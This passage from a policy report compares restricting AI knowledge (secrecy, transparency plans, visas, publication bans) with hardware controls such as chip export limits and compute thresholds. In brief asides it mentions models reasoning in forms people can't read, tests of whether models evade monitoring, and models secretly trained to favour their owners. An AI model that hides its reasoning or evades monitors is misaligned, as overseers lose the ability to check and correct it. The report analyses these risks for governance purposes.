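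Giving overseers confidential access lets more people know a secret, but this may add little risk if many employees already know it. Suppose 300 employees each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking some information in a year. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. Adding twenty legislators and officials with the same chance of leaking lowers it to 4.0 per cent. These figures are invented, and the added risk could be larger because a parliament's computers may be easier to break into than a company's. Still, the case for giving overseers access is stronger for widely shared secrets than for one that only five people know.

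Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that access for a few evaluators is not enough. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, because researchers have not settled how to measure the risk. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can interpret it themselves. Publishing the evidence would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

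Cotra says companies would benefit too, because they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from published documents. Legal and social barriers make private exchanges between competitors difficult, but current publications often lack the detail a company needs to copy a method and test it on its own systems. She concedes that investigators will always have to leave some things out. METR's report on an earlier incident described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

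### The case against security by concealment

Computer security experts have long distrusted systems that rely on keeping their design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key, a short secret that users can change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system".

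Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this experience to AI. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. But relying on concealment as the main protection is dangerous, because designers may leave in place flaws that outsiders would have found, and those flaws exist even if no one has published an attack on them.

For example, secrecy hid a weakness in the TETRA radio standard from most of its users for decades. Police forces and infrastructure operators use TETRA in many countries. Its encryption methods stayed secret from the 1990s until Dutch researchers extracted them from a radio and published their findings in 2023. One method nominally used an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits. An attacker therefore had to try only 2^32 keys, or about 4 billion, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The full key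 would have required trying about 280 trillion times as many. The standards body later decided to publish the methods.

The argument applies to AI companies' defences. If a company keeps secret how it monitors its models or blocks dangerous requests, outsiders can't warn it that the method is weak. Publishing the method helps only if someone examines it and the company fixes the flaws they find. Hall and colleagues note the same condition for open-source software.

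The argument for publishing ciphers is much weaker for a training method that makes models more capable. Publishing a cipher can lead to a stronger one that protects its users, but publishing a cheaper way to train models gives attackers and defenders the same new ability, and experts who examine it may make it cheaper still. A leaked training method also has no key that can be changed to restore security. Whether publication reduces harm depends on who can use the method first and whether a defence exists, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

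A government that keeps such a method secret can still use Kerckhoffs's principle. It should assume that rivals will eventually learn the method, and should build defences that would work even then. In biology, that could mean developing vaccines and monitoring disease as well as restricting data.

### Secrecy between states and Plan A

When states hide their AI research from each other, each may assume that the others are building weapons. Georgy Flerov inferred a weapons programme in 1942 from the sudden lack of papers on fission, and a government today could draw a similar conclusion from a closed laboratory. Such secrecy would make it hard for the United States and China to agree to slow down, since each would need to know that the other was complying.

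*AI 2040* contains the most detailed proposal for ending this secrecy. The scenario is by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. In Plan A, the nonprofit's name for what it thinks governments should do, the United States and China regulate advanced AI jointly and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

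A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, sets out how much of the research each side and the public would see. Under its preferred version, called total research transparency, companies would still own and run their data centres, but American and Chinese monitors would ensure that the machines recorded all experiments. The public could search nearly all the code, results and AI reasoning, and anyone could buy computing time to run experiments in the data centres. Weights, some datasets and some training settings would stay hidden.

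To protect the weights, the plan limits all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 23 days to send out. A thief would also have to disguise the file, because a public database would keep a copy of everything sent. The limit doesn't contain algorithms, since a training method can fit in a few pages, and the plan accepts that they will spread.

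The plan also considers stricter versions and roughly estimates the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under each. The last column of the table applies these shares to a secret project over five years, assuming methods elsewhere improve threefold a year. If a share f leaks, the compute the project needs falls by a factor of 3^(5f).

| Version | What leaves the research data centres | Share that leaks | Project's gain over five years |
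|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except weights, some data and some settings | 67% | 40 times |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports, researchers going home, and weights sent to other guarded data centres | 47% | 13 times |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights sent to other guarded data centres, while researchers stay on site | 14% | 2 times |

The calculation assumes that the secret project discovers nothing itself. It shows why the plan also includes regulatory limits on new algorithms. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the gain under total transparency would fall from 40-fold to about 4-fold.

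*AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Under secrecy, the only experts who could advise officials on the latest research would work for the companies being regulated. With open records, academics and competitors could find mistakes in a company's safety case, the argument that its model is safe enough. Cheating would also be harder, because a violator could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for.

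Transparency could also weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a company is considering a design in which models reason in a form people can't read. The design might make models more capable but harder to monitor. If competitors could copy the design immediately, the company would take the risk without keeping the advantage.

The incentive argument doesn't apply to people outside the agreement, who would receive the published algorithms without having to follow its rules. If someone found a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, total transparency would give it to everyone, and monitoring large data centres would no longer help. Filtered transparency would protect better, although, judging by the plan's own figures, nearly half of algorithmic progress would still leak.

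*AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. It also predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch will oppose full openness. Its estimates come from people who say they are not security experts.

Even if governments could see each other's research, they would still have to agree on what to do about it. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and organisations around the world notice. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute over such a result. Transparency might then start a crisis sooner, because governments would learn of a worrying result before they had agreed whether to allow it.

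Arms control offers a narrower way to check claims without exposing secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that could confirm a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Inspectors would see only a pass or a fail. The three parties never put the system into regular use. A similar check could confirm that an AI company had stayed within an agreed limit, but it would not help inspectors judge an unfamiliar method.

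### Keeping safety work open

Supporters of restriction can reply that most of this harm comes from controls that are too broad. Governments and companies could publish safety research, test results and accident reports, and withhold only the few findings that would help someone build dangerous AI. The proposed controls on pathogen data are narrow in this way, as was the restraint Anthropic and OpenAI showed over their cryptography findings.

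Those cases are easier because experts can say what the dangerous information would let someone do, but many results about training AI serve both safety and capability. For example, researchers interested in safety helped develop the method of using human ratings to train models to follow people's wishes. In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method made models better at following instructions and much more useful, and it was central to ChatGPT's success. A rule that kept safety work open would have allowed its publication, while a rule against publishing major gains in capability would have prevented it.

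Summaries of safety work don't fully solve this problem either. Cotra wants enough detail for another company to reproduce a method, but describing in detail how a company trains a model to behave well also reveals how it trains models. Redactions can make the problem worse, as in METR's assessment, where they removed evidence about risk that outsiders needed.

Companies could still publish much more without giving away their best methods. They could release the results of dangerous-capability tests, descriptions of failures and the rules for stopping a training run. Few of these would help a competitor build a better model. They could also publish sensitive measurements after a delay. Anthropic has already released one such record, which shows how well its models predict text.

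Someone has to decide case by case about results that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A company has a commercial reason to call its most profitable findings dangerous. An outside reviewer would have less reason to do so, but would need to see the findings first.

### A few firms with the best AI

Secrecy can also concentrate power. A company that keeps its methods private can stay ahead of competitors, earn more and spend it on further research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60 per cent in 2023. If AI does a growing share of the research, the companies with the best private models could also improve them fastest.

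*AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that control of the best AI will increasingly bring economic and military power. Selling access does little to share that power, because in a crisis a company or government can change what the AI will do or switch it off. With many capable companies in several countries, a user who distrusts one could turn to another.

Publishing methods would not by itself give universities and poorer countries equal power, because these groups would still lack the compute to train the largest models. It would mainly benefit other large companies and states. That may be enough to prevent a monopoly, but some of those states could use the methods for surveillance or weapons.

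Supporters of restriction can also argue that a few companies are easier to regulate than hundreds, which is plausible if regulators can see what those companies are doing. A company could train a model to favour its owners or a political party and hide this from users, and a government could secretly order it to do so. Customers might never discover the bias by asking the model questions, but an inspector with the training records would have a much better chance. A government that helps a few companies keep their methods secret therefore has a greater need for independent inspectors, including some who don't answer to the government.

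## How do they compare with controls on computing hardware?

The usual alternative to restricting knowledge is restricting chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the standard case for doing so, based on four properties of advanced chips.

### Four properties of chips

Advanced chips are detectable because frontier training takes tens of thousands of them, usually in a data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, meaning their holder can stop others from using them. A cloud company can disconnect a customer or expel a hacker it has detected, but nobody can take back an idea once it has been stolen.

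Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how fast each type works. The supply chain is also highly concentrated. When the study appeared in 2024, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for the main type of AI chip in data centres, and TSMC made most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC depended on ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over a few companies could therefore affect the world's supply.

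The study rates the other inputs on the same four properties.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Algorithmic insights are hardest to control because anyone can copy a published method, and an outsider can rarely tell which methods a company uses. The "low" rating for excludability fits published methods better than unpublished ones, which a company can protect for a while. People are easier to find than ideas, and a government can refuse them visas. But it can't easily measure what they know, and civil liberties limit how closely it may watch them.

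The ratings for data average over cases as different as public web text and unpublished measurements of a dangerous virus.

The study does not rate model outputs, which have some of the advantages that make chips easier to control. Only a few companies sell access to frontier models, and they count every token to bill for it. But a request from a company distilling the model can look like any other, and the seller can't take back an answer once the customer has it.

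### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

People also get around hardware controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the smuggling network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in data centres in other countries.

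If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, enough for a very large training run. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, and a developer would need to gather thousands of them in one place.

Smuggling weakens a hardware control less than a leak weakens a secret. If a smuggler gets one chip in ten past customs, the buyer receives a tenth of the computing power it ordered. But a single employee who describes a method to a competitor may give away all of it, and the competitor can then use the method on every chip it owns.

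Restricted countries can also make their own chips. A US export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei partly compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. In January 2026, however, Zhipu AI released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

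Chinese companies were still short of computing power in 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Export controls probably explain part of the gap, but the two Chinese companies also have less money.

Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that American policy relies too much on compute. They point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek used a chip that American officials banned from sale to China in October 2023, after realising that their first limits were too loose.

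Their military examples are stronger. Ukrainian forces run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on cheap hardware that no export control could keep from an army. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this limit and says small specialised systems need other kinds of regulation.

Gupta and Reddie also object that governments easily bargain away a hardware limit when nobody has defined the harm it should prevent. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Governments can bargain away controls on knowledge too, but they can at least resume restricting chips that have not yet been sold.

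### Can anyone check how much compute a model took?

Officials can count chips more easily than they can find out how the chips were used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Current laws that use compute limits rely on self-reported figures from companies.

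Some tools already work when the data centre's owner cooperates. Cloud companies keep billing records, and software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from patterns of power and network use. No one has systematically tested that software against a customer who disguises the work, and a customer can split a job among several cloud companies.

A meter built into each chip would be harder to evade. One design adds 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent, so they would take up little space. But according to estimates Ansari cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to deploy enough of them. If work had started in April 2026, widespread use would begin between late 2031 and 2034.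 By then chip production may be less concentrated, and some manufacturers might refuse to install the meters.

A regulator would also have to look beyond the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used elsewhere. OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If it used them all for one training run at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in under two days. A register of chips can show which companies could train a frontier model, but not whether any of them is doing so.

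### Thresholds and the Claude models of 2026

Laws and treaty proposals often estimate how dangerous a model might be from the number of operations used to train it. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law applies above 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include limits, with bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.

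On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and said that training compute was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model could do.

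IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the figures. Companies usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, so even an input that is easy to measure in principle can be hard for outsiders to measure.

The next day, in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, a limit at that level would still cover the most capable models for now.

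Given the disclosure, a ban starting at 10^27 operations would have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some record-setting ones. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much stricter, banning training above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, is already over the limit, so the treaty would probably cover nearly all of the Claude models too.

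Even this limit would become less effective as methods improve, like the fixed limits in China's draft catalogue. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations today and the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year. The requirement would drop to the limit of 10^24 in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), or 2.6 years if it fell sixfold each year. For a record-setting model that took only 10^25 operations, the requirement would reach the limit in half the time.

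The hardware that a violator must hide shrinks at the same rate. At 40 per cent of peak speed, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year, and about 80 can perform 10^24. MIRI's treaty accounts for this by regulating clusters of as few as 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But a government would have to find very small installations, and many ordinary companies and universities own that many chips.

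Officials can lower a compute threshold as methods improve, but each reduction covers more developers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for regulating large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objected that the threshold could burden smaller developers and help richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would answer much of that objection, but a small company could then train a dangerous model without being covered.

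Other measurements could supplement compute. OpenAI proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, but later reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing that score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction scores, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic therefore proposes testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research. These tests measure the danger more directly, but a regulator can run them only after the model exists, whereas a company can estimate compute before training begins.

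### How much compute does a new idea take?

Hardware controls might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need chips to test ideas. To investigate how much computing power they need, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used each innovation's original publication to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

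Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now perform in roughly 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and could be shown to work without a full training run. Some of these still required a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the experiments for ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

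Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half, as Scher noted, and so would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that China probably already has enough hardware to keep discovering new methods despite export controls.

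The estimates could be too low, because publications leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method helps large models. They could also be too high, because researchers with fewer chips would design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also leaves out secret innovations at closed companies and everything developers do after the main training run, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

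Compute caps may have more effect in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold each year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that trend continued, the typical innovation of this kind would use 10^24 operations by 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. But the growth partly reflects what researchers could afford, so it doesn't prove that later ideas needed that much compute.

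### Halving the compute for research

The L^0.55 × C^0.45 model that Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, with L for research labour and C for research compute, gives a more favourable view of hardware controls. If a government halves a developer's research compute and labour stays the same, the rate of progress falls to:

0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73

In this model, halving a developer's compute slows progress by about 27 per cent. To compensate, the developer would need 2^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.8 times as much labour. Halving labour instead would slow progress by about 32 per cent. Labour and compute therefore matter about equally in the model, so the case for controlling chips depends mainly on how much easier they are to withhold than labour.

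The exponents are informed guesses that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He also considers compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and the choice of exponent makes a large difference.

| Exponent for compute | Slowdown if research compute halves | Slowdown if it falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19% | 50% |
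| 0.45 | 27% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 38% | 80% |

METR (2026) guessed in July that overall research would go twice as fast once AI made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. That implies an exponent for labour of ln 2 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's. The agreement is mildly encouraging, although neither figure was measured.

The form of the equation is also uncertain. It multiplies labour by compute, which implies that enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips. But if researchers reach a point where they can do nothing more without experiments, a chip shortage would slow them much more than the equation predicts. Greenblatt expects his version to be roughly right for changes of less than thirtyfold.

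*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Halving the growth rate of compute is different from halving a developer's compute, so the result can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 27 per cent.

Automating research makes chip controls stronger, because the AI systems doing the research also run on chips. If AI systems did all of a developer's research, halving the developer's total compute would halve both labour (L) and compute (C) in Greenblatt's equation, and progress would slow by 50 per cent instead of 27. Visa and employment rules would not restrict the AI systems' labour.

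### Chips and secrets protect each other

A shortage of chips reduces the value of stolen knowledge, partly because many methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. The method might make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient, so a thief with few chips would gain little from it.

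Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, a rival that steals a training method might need the developer's data as well as enough chips.

Restrictions on knowledge in turn help keep hardware controls effective, because when a more efficient method spreads, everyone can do more with the chips they already have, including smuggled ones. A speculative figure based on Scher's guess is that a research ban might slow algorithmic progress to 1.12-fold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would remain above MIRI's limit of 10^24 for about 42 years instead of four.

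The two kinds of control can also work against each other. A company that can't buy enough chips has a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and if it publishes them, as DeepSeek does, groups with even fewer chips can benefit. Barnett expects strict caps to push researchers towards methods that suit small computers, which are the hardest to monitor.

### Rating the measures

In the table below, low durability means a delay of months, medium means roughly one to five years, and high means longer. Cost includes harm to people the measure doesn't target.

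Chip export controls get a medium rating for feasibility because officials can block large sales but miss some smuggling and chip rentals abroad. The controls can delay rivals for years, since building a competitive chip industry is slow, but they have fairly large drawbacks because sellers lose business and harmless buyers face restrictions. They can slow companies and states that need many chips but do little about small groups, which can run open-weight models on ordinary hardware.

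Limits on computing power, enforced by inspections, are feasible for large data centres, though inspectors lack reliable meters for measuring its use. The limits will remain effective only if officials lower them as methods improve. Inspections could expose trade secrets and burden law-abiding developers. They work mainly against companies, because a state can refuse to admit inspectors.

A company can restrict access to its files but not what its employees remember, so internal secrecy is only moderately feasible. Secrecy may delay rivals by months if an idea is visible and by a year or more if it is hidden. It also slows the company's research and keeps evidence from overseers. It can keep out small groups and some competitors, but probably not a determined intelligence service.

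Voluntary restraint on publishing training methods seldom lasts, because anyone else who discovers a method can publish it. Restraint also delays outside checks, and it mainly hinders small groups that depend on published work. Legal bans on publication face constitutional obstacles in the United States, don't bind researchers abroad, and would seriously harm science. They would restrain domestic companies more than anyone else.

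A ban on research is hard to enforce because many experiments need few chips. The ban could last a long time if nearly every country joined and inspectors also monitored hardware, but it would require intrusive surveillance and stop useful work. Companies would be easier to stop than states with secret projects.

Export licences for know-how work on sales and takeovers because these leave a record of contracts and payments. The licences can therefore stop foreign companies that try to buy technology openly. But people can quickly get around them by publishing the know-how or sharing it in conversation. The licences also require companies to track the nationality of their staff.

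Governments can easily refuse a visa, but the applicant can study elsewhere, so the delay is usually short. Narrow screening of applicants has few drawbacks and may slightly slow a state's military research. Exit bans are also easy to enforce at a border, and they can keep a known expert in the country for years. They can stop foreign companies from hiring particular experts, but they seriously restrict people's freedom and discourage experts who are abroad from returning.

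Paid notice is aimed at competing companies. It works where courts enforce it, which California's do not, and it usually lasts no more than a year. Employers have to pay salaries during the notice period and the field loses some research, but only for the few people who leave.

Access controls on new hazardous data are fairly feasible while few laboratories hold the data. They could delay small groups for years, though a state could repeat the experiments to get the data. The controls would affect only about 1 per cent of biological data, so the burden on research is low if committees decide quickly.

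Defences against distillation are aimed at competing companies. They can block many suspicious accounts, but competitors can switch to another model or collect ordinary answers. The defences therefore delay competitors by months at most, and they inconvenience honest customers and researchers.

| Measure | Feasibility | Durability | Cost | Target it can stop or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Medium | Medium | Medium | Companies and states |
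| Compute limits with inspections | Medium | Medium, if officials keep lowering them | Medium | Companies; states that admit inspectors |
| Secrecy inside companies | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Small groups and some companies |
| Voluntary publication restraint | Low for training methods | Low | Medium | Small groups |
| Legal bans on publication | Low | Low | High | Domestic companies |
| Bans on research | Low | High, if nearly universal and backed by hardware monitoring | High | Companies |
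| Export licences for know-how | Medium | Low | Medium | Foreign companies that buy openly |
| Narrow visa screening | High | Low | Low | States, slightly |
| Exit bans on experts | High | Medium | High | Foreign companies |
| Paid notice | Medium | Low | Low | Companies |
| Access controls on new hazardous data | Medium | Medium | Low | Small groups |
| Defences against distillation | Medium | Low | Medium | Companies |
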